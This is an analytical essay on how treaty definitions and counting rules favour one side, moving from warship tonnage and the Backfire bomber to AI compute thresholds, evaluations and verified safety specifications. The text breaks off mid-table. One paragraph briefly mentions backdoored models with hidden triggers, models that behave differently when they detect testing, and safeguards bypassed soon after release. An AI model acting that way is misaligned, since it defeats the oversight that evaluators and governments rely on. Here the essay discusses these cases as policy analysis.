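# Definitions and counting rules that favour one side: from arms control to negotiated AI safety specifications

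## What a definition does in an arms agreement and in an AI safety specification

Arms control agreements limit weapons, and the parties have to define what a limit measures before it can bind anyone. Suppose two navies accept the same ceiling on the weight of a warship. One must cross an ocean to fight and needs large fuel tanks, while the other expects to fight near its own ports. If fuel counts towards the weight, the first navy has to give up a ton of guns, armour or other equipment for every ton of oil a ship carries. If fuel doesn't count, it can use that weight for guns and armour and build a stronger ship. The rule on fuel therefore determines which navy benefits more from the same ceiling.

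A rule of this kind is an asymmetric definition, one that applies to all parties in the same words but burdens some more than others. Such definitions are an old problem in arms control, and the problem may return with artificial intelligence. Researchers have proposed international limits on the most powerful AI systems and mathematical statements of what such a system must never do. Rival governments would have to agree on the definitions that both depend on.

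### The parts of a limit

To set a single numerical limit, drafters have to make at least six decisions. They name the thing they want to limit and choose a unit of account, the quantity in which they state the limit. They set a threshold above which an item falls under the rule. If the rule concerns performance, they fix test conditions, the assumptions for measuring or calculating the figure. They write a counting rule that assigns each item a number for treaty purposes, which may differ from its real load or capability. Finally, they decide which items to exempt, although these could serve the same purpose as the items the rule covers.

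A recent definition of "large-scale" AI contains all six. It comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. The paper had not yet gone through formal peer review. It uses the definition only to set the scope of the study, and nobody has proposed it as treaty text, but it shows what such a text would have to settle.

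| Part | A weapons example | "Large-scale AI" in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thing named | Warships, or missiles | AI development and deployment |
| Unit of account | Tons, with or without fuel | Computation, expressed in chips and months |
| Threshold | The range above which a missile falls under the treaty | Thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months |
| Test conditions | The load an aircraft carries when someone works out its range | Chips working at the rate that is common in the industry |
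| Counting rule | A fixed number of warheads for each missile, whatever it really carries | Chips in many places count as one cluster if a single entity controls them |
| Exemptions | Rockets that launch satellites | Small models, and small-scale use of powerful ones |

Baker and colleagues have sensible reasons for these choices. A much lower threshold would intrude on consumer hardware, and a much higher one might miss future systems that threaten national security. They avoid tying the definition to today's leading chips because industrial computing power may be consumer-grade some years later. Still, the choices would affect countries unevenly. Under the single-entity rule, a country where a few companies own most of the chips would have more to declare than a country with the same number of chips spread over many small owners. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of the exemption,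 which is that a powerful model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous.

### Burden

A party's burden is what it must give up or forgo, compared with its plans, in order to comply. Write $m_i(d)$ for the planned holdings of party $i$ as definition $d$ measures them, and $L$ for the limit. Then the burden is

$$b_i(d) = \max(0,\; m_i(d) - L)$$

A party must cut its plans by the amount they exceed the limit, so a party whose plans already fit under it cuts nothing.

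A definition that applies equally to both sides can burden one more than the other. Suppose a treaty limits each ship's weight to 100. Navies A and B each plan a ship that weighs 100 without fuel, but A's carries 20 of fuel and B's carries 5. If fuel doesn't count, neither navy has to cut anything. If fuel counts, A must cut 20 and B must cut 5, even though the limit and the plans haven't changed.

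The formula is crude. It ignores spare room under the limit, so if the negotiators count fuel and raise the limit to 120, both burdens drop to zero even though B can now add 15 to its ship and A can add nothing. It also assumes the plans are known, but governments keep many of them secret, and a government that wants credit for a sacrifice has a reason to exaggerate what it planned to build.

An asymmetric definition is harder to spot than an openly unequal limit. Anyone can see the inequality in a treaty that gives one party 100 ships and another 60. If the treaty gives both parties the same number under a definition that suits one of them, a reader can spot the advantage only by knowing what each side was planning.

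In AI, the two sides' plans would differ from the start because one side leads. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that the signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on the size of that gap. By the formula above, a cap set between the follower's plans and the leader's would restrict only the leader, at least until the follower's plans reached the cap.

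### AI models, evaluations and specifications

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the code that runs it. A training process adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Because nobody chose the weights individually, nobody can reliably tell from them what the model can do, so developers have to test it.

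A capability evaluation is a test of this sort. Evaluators give a model a set of tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software, and score what it produces. Baker and colleagues describe a possible international rule that would rely on such tests. Developers would have to measure how much a future model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and if the risk looked unmanageable, they would have to address it before deploying the model at scale.

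A safety specification is a precise statement of what an AI system must or must not bring about. For a self-driving car, it might contain traffic rules and a ban on causing physical harm. For a system that designs drugs, it might limit how dangerous a proposed molecule can be. A specification covers every case within its scope, including those nobody thought of, whereas an evaluation scores a system only on the cases the evaluators tried.

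Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing alone cannot show that a system meets such a statement. They point out that evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could plant a backdoor, bad behaviour set off by a hidden trigger, and testers would have no practical way to find it unless they knew the trigger. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

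They grant that tests can support numerical claims. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles on the same kind of roads. (At the usual 95% confidence level, though, that record only supports a rate below about three per million.) But the inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

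### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an alternative, a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components, which can be illustrated with an AI system that controls a power grid.

The *safety specification* is a formal statement of what the controller must achieve, for instance that the grid's frequency never leaves a safe band. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the controller's environment, including how the grid responds to each command, how demand varies, and what an attacker might do. It must show what would happen in the world if the AI produced a given output. The *verifier* uses both to check the AI system and issues a certificate, which is either a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or a bound on the probability that it fails.

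The proof holds only "relative to the world model", so errors in the model weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps supports a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the real system complies. Over a thousand steps, with an error chance of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound is about 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake. With an error chance of one in a million, it is 99.9%.

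An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, as in the calculation above. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The last reply seems right, though it only shows that the approach is no worse off than its rivals. The argument from dangerous systems is weaker, because a system could act very effectively without anyone being able to extract what it knows in a form that people can audit. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues concede a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They propose listing a set of ways people might behave and requiring the proof to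 hold for all of them, which is safer but makes the proof harder as the set gets wider.

Engineers already write specifications for narrow properties, such as collision avoidance in robots. Dalrymple and colleagues place such hand-written rules at level 3 on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts). General-purpose systems need specifications much higher on that scale. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, which is a vague word with edge cases that people dispute. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. These are political choices, and whoever makes them, or writes the world model, can bias the result before any proof begins.

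The main public test of these ideas has moved away from international agreement. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, started a programme in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, now lists its funding as £59m. The original plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy, and so build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only with verified assurances.

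In late 2025 Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the team would develop would soon arrive anyway. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the £18m for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become "less likely". ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems. It is now spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, and the programme ends in 2027.

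So the work continues, but mostly on proving that particular software and hardware is secure, a much smaller task than certifying a general-purpose model to a rival government. Some of the remaining research does bear on that larger task. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, lists two open problems: how to combine different groups' risk preferences into one specification, and how a party that did not produce a proof can know that it applies to the system in question.

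### How AI models differ from weapons

Arms control developed around objects that outsiders can see. States watch each other's forces with satellites and electronic surveillance, and a shipyard or a missile silo is hard to hide. But observation from outside was not always enough. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned Moscow's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, which looked identical from outside and differed in its warheads. Inspectors needed technical means to tell them apart. The paper finds no comparable method for detecting a harmful AI system before it does harm.

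A satellite may find a data centre, but Baker and colleagues stress that this is far from knowing what its chips are computing. A state might also hide or disperse the chips. Inspecting the model itself would bring inspectors close to weights and code that its owner has strong reasons to keep secret. The paper describes six ways to verify compliance, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and concludes that violators could probably get around the technical ones until research makes significant progress.

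A model can also be copied for almost nothing, whereas a second warship costs roughly as much as the first and takes years to build. A modest amount of further training can then change the copy's behaviour or remove its safeguards. A treaty that counts models therefore needs to define when two files are the same model, a question that has no close parallel for ships.

Chips are the exception. They are physical and expensive, and the largest projects need thousands of them, so computing power is an attractive target for limits. But Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under the cap. Naval architects also learned to get more out of each ton, so compute caps differ from tonnage limits only in degree, though probably by a lot. Baker and colleagues make the related point that proving a developer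 trained a model with fewer than some number of operations does not show that the number has anything to do with the danger.

Finke discusses when an agreement should relax its limits, and observes that the conditions that best track real risk tend to be the hardest to judge without dispute. The same seems true of the limits themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that where strict verification proves unworkable, some researchers draw other lessons from the nuclear record and look to norms, transparency and confidence-building measures.

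No rival states have yet negotiated a safety specification for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue. In November their presidents reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Any account of how definitions would work in an AI treaty therefore has to argue from analogy with arms control, existing AI rules, and model evaluation results.

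## What is measured: warship tonnage and training compute

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which stopped a race in battleship building. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) explains that all five had economic reasons to avoid the race, and many of their voters blamed earlier arms races for the First World War. The treaty's main limits were on displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. But a warship's displacement changes by thousands of tons during a voyage as the ship burns fuel and uses up stores, so the negotiators had to decide which load to count.

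### Why fuel didn't count

They settled on "standard displacement". The text, printed in HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), defines it as the weight of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". That includes ammunition, provisions, drinking water and everything else the ship would carry in war, but the definition ends "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". (Feed water is the fresh water that boilers turn into steam, and the reserve is the spare supply.)

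The treaty then set totals in this unit for two kinds of ship. Capital ships were the battleships and battlecruisers.

| Total allowed, in tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Carriers could weigh up to 27,000 tons, though each country could have two larger ones. Almost all other warships, in practice cruisers and smaller ships, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. There was no limit on each country's cruiser total because Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept.

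*The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, describes the argument over whether to count fuel. The obvious approach was to weigh each ship with some fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions on board, such as half or two-thirds. The American delegates objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed much more range than other navies' ships. If fuel counted, an American ship would be substantially weaker than an Italian ship of the same treaty weight, which only had to fight in the Mediterranean. According to *The Treaty Battleships*, a hobbyist's history, the Americans also wanted to leave out stores, but the other delegations refused.

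Other accounts credit the British with leaving out fuel, and apply the same argument to their scattered empire. Both accounts could be true, since both navies sailed long distances and stood to gain.

Suppose two navies build up to the 35,000-ton cap. One needs 6,000 tons of fuel for its missions and the other needs 2,500. (These are invented figures, though not wild ones, since Britain's battleship *Nelson* carried about 3,800 tons.)

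| | Long-range navy | Short-range navy |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel needed | 6,000 | 2,500 |
| Left for the ship if fuel counts | 29,000 | 32,500 |
| Left for the ship if fuel doesn't count | 35,000 | 35,000 |

If fuel counts toward the limit, the short-range navy has 3,500 tons more than the long-range navy for hull, engines, guns and armour. Excluding fuel lets both build heavier ships and removes this difference, because the long-range navy gains 6,000 tons and the short-range navy only 2,500.

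The negotiators seem to have agreed on a tonnage limit for new battleships before they agreed on how to define a ton. Navy General Board, a naval history site, recounts from the British minutes that in mid-December 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pressed the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, to limit two new battleships to 35,000 tons each. Balfour wanted two ships of the G3 design, at about 48,000 tons each, but he gave way. Three weeks later, Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922) reported from Washington that the conference's naval experts had agreed on a "standard ton" for replacement ships. If that order is right, the experts could still change how strong a 35,000-ton ship would be after the politicians had settled the figure.

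The G3 also shows why a party's burden is hard to calculate. Britain had ordered four of these ships shortly before the conference, and the official tally of what it would scrap included all four. Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that Britain placed the orders only as bargaining chips and that the Treasury never meant to pay for them. If so, Britain got credit for giving up ships it was never going to build. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* instead describes the orders as a backup plan in case the talks failed.

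### What designers did with the weight

Balfour's two battleships became *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Their designers were the first to work under a hard limit on displacement, and much of what they did was good engineering that got more fighting power out of each ton without taking advantage of the definition. They put all three main gun turrets close together at the front, so that a smaller area needed the thickest armour. They also used stronger steel, aluminium fittings, and decks of Douglas fir instead of teak.

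The British designers also used water to protect the ships. Each hull had an empty compartment with a water-filled one behind it, which together absorbed the blast of a torpedo. There were engineering reasons for this, since an earlier system of sealed steel tubes had corroded badly in the battlecruiser *Hood*. But Naval Gazing's *Underwater Protection Part 2* points out that Britain didn't count the water towards the ships' treaty weight. Filling the compartments added 2,870 tons. The British argued that the water wasn't part of the standard load, and tried to hide the practice from the other powers, but most of them noticed.

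Navypedia's *Nelson battleships* lists *Nelson* at 33,313 tons standard and *Rodney* at 33,730. With the water included, they come to about 36,200 and 36,600 tons, so both would have broken the limit. The British reading of the treaty also looks weak. The definition leaves out fuel and reserve feed water, and this water was neither. It was part of the ship's protection, and the navy surely intended to carry it in war. American ships used oil in the same role, and oil is fuel, so the definition does leave it out.

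The United States interpreted another clause loosely. The treaty let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The Americans chose *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two unfinished battlecruisers, but found that they couldn't turn them into effective carriers at that weight. Another clause allowed an extra 3,000 tons per ship for protecting "existing tonnage" against air and submarine attack, and the United States decided that this covered its two conversions. Naval Gazing reports that the navy listed them at 33,000 tons, with an asterisk, when they really displaced 36,000. Using the lower figure left the United States 69,000 tons for other carriers under its 135,000-ton limit, instead of 63,000.

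The definition of a carrier covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller ship with a flight deck didn't count towards Japan's 81,000-ton limit. By the usual account, Japan planned the small carrier *Ryujo*, laid down in 1929, to be under 10,000 tons for this reason. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 ended this exemption before the ship was finished. Somogyi and Blanton note that design flaws forced Japan to modify *Ryujo* several times to make it stable and seaworthy.

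These three cases involved different parts of the definition. Britain relied on a doubtful reading of what the unit excluded, the United States applied an allowance to ships it wasn't written for, and Japan planned a ship below a threshold. Japan also cheated outright by building cruisers well over their declared weight. Outsiders could estimate a ship's size, but not closely enough to catch every lie. The blog's author guesses that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30%.

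Even the items that counted left room for choice. In Hansard (1931), the record of Britain's parliament, an MP asked how the Admiralty calculated standard displacement. The Admiralty allowed 320 pounds for each sailor and his belongings, which comes to about 190 tons for the crew of *Nelson*. But nine years after the signing, it didn't know what weight other navies allowed, how many weeks of provisions they included, or how many rounds of ammunition per gun. Ships already completed in 1922 kept their old national ratings instead of using the new unit, as a minister explained in Hansard (1929), so for years the fleets' totals mixed weights that countries had calculated in different ways.

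### Was the American argument true?

The definition helped the navies that sailed furthest, above all the American one. The Americans had argued for it, but their self-interest didn't make the argument wrong. A ship that has to cross the Pacific needs more fuel than one that stays in the Mediterranean, and anyone could check the distances on a map. Fuel also isn't fighting strength in the way a gun is, because a ship burns much of it on the way to battle.

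Another part of the treaty strengthened the argument. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60% in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of the western Pacific. Without new bases, American ships would depend more on the fuel they carried from home. The ban therefore made range more valuable to the United States, and a unit that left out fuel meant that the fuel needed for that range did not count towards the American limit.

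The definition didn't eliminate the short-range navy's advantage either. Large fuel tanks need a larger hull, and the empty tanks and the hull both counted towards tonnage. Naval Gazing judges that the American ship would still be weaker, all else equal, but that the fight would be much more even.

Still, the distances did not require negotiators to leave fuel out of the tonnage entirely. They could have counted half of it, or exempted a fixed amount for every navy and counted the rest. It is also not obvious that a treaty should compensate for geography at all. Japan could have replied that the Pacific was a natural defence for both countries, and that a rule that made it easier to cross favoured whichever country wanted to cross it. The American claim was true, but it supported a range of rules, and the one adopted was among the most favourable to the Americans.

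In June 1927, at the opening of a naval conference in Geneva, the United States proposed limits of 3,000 tons for a destroyer and 10,000 for a cruiser, both without fuel. *Disputed Points*, a newspaper report from the time on Papers Past, describes surprise in British circles, partly because fuel would add several hundred tons to each ship. Britain had accepted the same exclusion for battleships five years earlier, but now it wanted smaller ships and objected to leaving out the fuel.

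### Operations as a unit

Existing AI rules use training compute as a proxy for how capable and dangerous a model might be, as tonnage was used for a warship's fighting power. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate. If a model has $N$ weights and its developer trains it on $D$ tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word), the total is about

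$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each token, training takes about six operations per weight used, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weight. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these figures gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

Another way to get the figure is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the usual precision, and developers typically achieve roughly 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would need about a month to perform $10^{25}$ operations and more than nine months for $10^{26}$.

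Legislators have used both numbers as thresholds, attaching duties to models above them but not forbidding anyone to train one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, went further in its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

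| Rule | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | $10^{26}$ | Developers must publish safety information, with heavier duties for those with revenue above 500 million dollars |
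| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | $10^{26}$ | Similar duties |
| MIRI's draft treaty | $10^{24}$ for a training run, $10^{23}$ for further training of an existing model | A ban |

MIRI's ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, which used more than three times the permitted training compute. The EU's threshold is three times what DeepSeek-V3 used, and California's is thirty times that amount.

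The EU counts floating-point operations, while California counts "integer or floating-point operations". Read literally, the EU's rule would miss a model trained with integer arithmetic. Training a large model this way is unlikely at present, but if it became practical, those operations would go uncounted, like *Nelson*'s water. The EU's preamble also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, which the Californian definition doesn't mention. All of these rules treat an 8-bit multiplication the same as a more precise 32-bit one, although chips can do several 8-bit multiplications in the time that one 32-bit multiplication takes.

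### What the count leaves out

Running a model also takes computation, and more of it can produce better answers. "Reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can also have a model try a problem many times and keep the most common result. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in two settings. It solved 75.7% of the puzzles in one setting and 87.5% in the other, which used about 172 times as much computation. The training compute was the same in both cases, so a treaty that counted only training would have treated them as the same system.

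Processing a token takes about $2N$ operations when the model is in use, a third of what it takes in training. Once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, its use has taken more computation than its training.

Better data doesn't appear in the count either. Training on a token of a well-explained proof takes as many operations as training on a token of advertising copy, and a developer who filters out the advertising gets a better model from the same compute. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and so benefit from the stronger model's training without repeating it.

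A count of training compute does not reflect improvements in method. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) demonstrated this by comparing two models trained with about the same amount of computation. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 60% for Gopher. The comparison showed that developers were making their models too large and training them too briefly. Anyone who read the paper could then build a better model under the same compute threshold.

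### How far a fixed threshold drifts

If methods improve steadily, a fixed threshold admits better models every year. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor $g$ each year. After $t$ years, a training run just below the threshold $T$ produces a model that would have needed

$$T_{\text{effective}} = T \times g^{t}$$

operations when the parties signed. The table gives the multiplier $g^t$ for two possible rates.

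| Years after signing | Gain of 3x a year | Gain of 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations at signing would fit under a threshold of $10^{25}$ after about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of 6, this would take about 1.3 years. The same model would fit under the threshold in MIRI's ban after 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one. To keep a threshold equally strict, the parties would have to cut it to a third or a sixth of its value every year.

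The rates are very uncertain, however. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3x a year down to 1.8x. Over three years, the gain would be about 150x at the fast end and about 6x at the slow end. The paper measured performance by how well models predict the next word, and it isn't clear that dangerous abilities follow the same curve.

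A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), questions whether a single rate exists. Gundlach and colleagues tested important inventions separately and found that most of the measured progress depended on scale. The largest part came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computation. For small models, progress had been far slower than the usual figures. If that holds for future inventions, a low cap such as MIRI's would drift more slowly than a high one, because it would keep everyone at a scale where the new methods help least.

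A cap would also change the behaviour that determines how fast algorithms improve. Developers test new methods by training models, so less computation means fewer large experiments, but a developer that can't use more computation has a stronger reason to look for better methods. MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient algorithms as well. That makes sense given the arithmetic, but it extends a limit on something countable to ideas, which are much harder to inspect.

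Thresholds that only trigger duties also drift in a second way. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that the computation used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year. As more developers reach that scale, more models cross the $10^{25}$ threshold, and the law covers companies that its drafters may not have had in mind. The same threshold therefore becomes stricter for developers who keep scaling up and looser for those who manage with less computation. The European Commission can amend its threshold for reasons like this, and California has ordered annual reviews of its definition from 2027.

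### Who gains from which unit

One hypothetical developer trains a large model with $20 \times 10^{24}$ operations and uses $5 \times 10^{24}$ a year to run it. Another trains a smaller model with $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations but lets it reason at length, so running it takes $30 \times 10^{24}$ a year.

| Unit and limit | Must the first developer cut? | Must the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only, limit of $10 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes, by $10 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
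| Training plus a year's use, limit of $30 \times 10^{24}$ | No, it totals $25 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes, by $5 \times 10^{24}$ |

Each developer could defend the unit that favours it with a true statement. The second could point out that training is a single large project, which is easier to define and monitor than millions of separate uses. The first could answer that the harm comes from what a model does when someone runs it.

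A rule that counted use only when the developer hosts it would also favour companies that publish their weights. They would have little to declare, because their users run the models on their own machines, while a company that serves its model from its own data centres would have to declare all of that computation. Several of China's leading developers publish their weights and the leading American companies mostly sell access, so such a rule would weigh more heavily on the American side. A rule that counted only training would favour anyone with plenty of chips left over for running models, which at present would help the United States.

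Counting chips, as the RAND definition of "large-scale" AI does, raises the same problem as counting warship tons, because the choice of unit can favour one side. If all high-end chips count the same, a country with slower ones needs more of them for the same work and reaches the limit sooner. American export limits have kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese developers, so China would do better with a count of operations. The United States would do better with a count of chips, and it could truthfully argue that inspectors can see chips but not operations.

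Some of these problems would disappear if the unit included efficiency. Anthropic used a similar unit in an earlier version of its safety policy. It promised new tests when a model's "effective compute", which accounts for better methods as well as more operations, had grown by a factor of four. In a treaty, such a unit would stop the drift and remove the advantage of developers with better methods. But the parties would need to agree on a figure for how good each developer's methods are, and those methods are among the secrets that AI companies guard most closely.

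It isn't clear which country would lose. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, and they are impressive, but the leading American companies publish much less, so outsiders can't compare the two sides with confidence. The delegates in Washington could measure distances across the Pacific, but a government that asked for an efficiency adjustment today would be asking its rival to accept a correction that neither could check without opening its own laboratories.

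## Under what conditions performance is measured: the Backfire bomber and AI evaluations

A treaty could avoid the problem of secret methods by limiting what a weapon or an AI model can do, instead of what goes into it. But the parties would then have to agree on test conditions, because performance depends heavily on them. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, argued for more than four years about the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber.

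### Why the bomber's range mattered

In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met in Vladivostok and agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 long-range nuclear delivery vehicles, counting missile launchers on land and on submarines as well as heavy bombers. Medium bombers didn't count toward the limit. Yet the published statement didn't mention bombers at all, according to Croker's *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*. Croker, a US Air Force colonel, studied the dispute over the Backfire at a State Department seminar in 1979 and 1980.

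The Soviet Union was just bringing into service the Tu-22M, a twin-engine supersonic bomber with swing wings, which NATO called the Backfire. Everyone agreed it could attack Western Europe and ships at sea. If it could also reach the United States, it was arguably a heavy bomber.

That classification would have required much larger Soviet reductions. SALT II, the treaty that grew out of the Vladivostok agreement, was to lower the ceiling to 2,250 in 1981, and Croker reports that Moscow would have had to destroy 200 to 250 weapons to meet it. American estimates put the future Backfire force at up to 400. If every Backfire had counted, the required Soviet reduction would have risen to 600 to 650, assuming that Moscow meant to build all 400. The required American reduction would have stayed the same, unless the definition also covered the FB-111, a smaller American bomber.

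Immediately after the summit, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told reporters that neither aircraft was a heavy bomber. Senator Henry Jackson and much of the Pentagon disagreed. In early 1975 the American draft of the treaty included the Backfire and the Soviet draft did not. The American delegation set up a working group on definitions, but its arguments became so bitter that the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, told the delegation in May to stop trying to define "heavy bomber".

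### How far a bomber can fly

For an aircraft in steady cruise, engineers estimate range with the Breguet equation:

$$R = \frac{v}{c}\cdot\frac{L}{D}\cdot\ln\frac{W_0}{W_1}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $c$ is the fuel the engines burn each hour per unit of thrust, and $L/D$ is the ratio of lift to drag. $W_0$ is the aircraft's weight at the start and $W_1$ is its weight after it has burned its fuel. Nearly every term depends on the mission the analyst assumes.

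The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a think-tank paper critical of American policy in the talks, reprints Western estimates from 1975 that the Backfire weighed 52 tonnes empty and carried 68 tonnes of fuel and 10 tonnes of weapons. With these weights, the logarithm is $\ln(130/62)$, or 0.74. With only 54 tonnes of fuel, the logarithm would be $\ln(116/62)$, or 0.63, and the range would be 15% shorter.

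By contrast, carrying 5 tonnes of weapons instead of 10 increases the range by about 6%. Croker's data sheet, which has slightly different weights, implies that a Backfire couldn't take off with full tanks and a full load of weapons, because together they would put it 17,000 pounds over its maximum weight. So the range "with maximum load" and the range "with maximum fuel" are figures for two different flights.

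Speed affects range more. The 1975 estimates put fuel use per kilogram of thrust at 0.64 kilograms an hour in normal flight and 2.1 with afterburners, which spray extra fuel into the exhaust. At twice the speed of sound, the plane would fly about 2.4 times as fast as in its normal cruise but burn 3.3 times as much fuel for the same thrust. Its range would fall by a quarter even if drag stayed the same, and drag rises steeply at that speed. Flying low also shortens the range, because the thicker air near the ground causes more drag. The same estimates give a radius of 6,000 km if the plane stays high throughout and 4,250 km if it drops low near the target to hide from radar.

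A bomber's reach also depends on whether the crew has to come back. Its combat radius, the farthest it can fly and still return, is roughly half its range. A crew that lands in a third country after the attack, or doesn't expect to land at all, can reach targets almost twice as far away. Refuelling in the air extends the range further, by an amount that depends on how many tankers the attacker has and where they can fly.

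### The competing American estimates

American analysts had no Backfire to examine, so they worked from photographs. They usually began studying a new Soviet aircraft by turning photographs into scale drawings, according to Herman's *Estimating Aircraft Performance*, an article written for the CIA. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* reports that analysts then calculated how much fuel the Backfire could hold and made assumptions about its engines and flight profile (the speed and altitude of each stage of the mission).

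The early studies, by American aerospace companies, the US Air Force and Britain's Royal Air Force, estimated long ranges for the bomber. They all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines were an improved version of those on a supersonic airliner, and that the aerodynamics were as good as they could be.

By 1976 the CIA had new intelligence and no longer accepted these assumptions. Part of the evidence is still secret, but the markings on a declassified CIA report suggest that it included satellite images and intercepted communications, and one source claims that the agency also had radio data from test flights. Its contractor, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, also reached a low estimate. The company's figures are known only indirectly, through the British aviation writer Bill Sweetman. He calculated from a grainy magazine photograph that the Backfire carried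 50 tonnes of fuel, reasoning that its thin outer wings held little and that tanks further forward would have unbalanced the plane as they emptied. A puzzled McDonnell Douglas engineer telephoned to ask how he had arrived at the same numbers as the engineer's own team.

The disagreement went into the National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976, the agencies' joint assessment of Soviet forces.

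| Agency | Range without refuelling | Ability to attack the US without refuelling |
|---|---|---|
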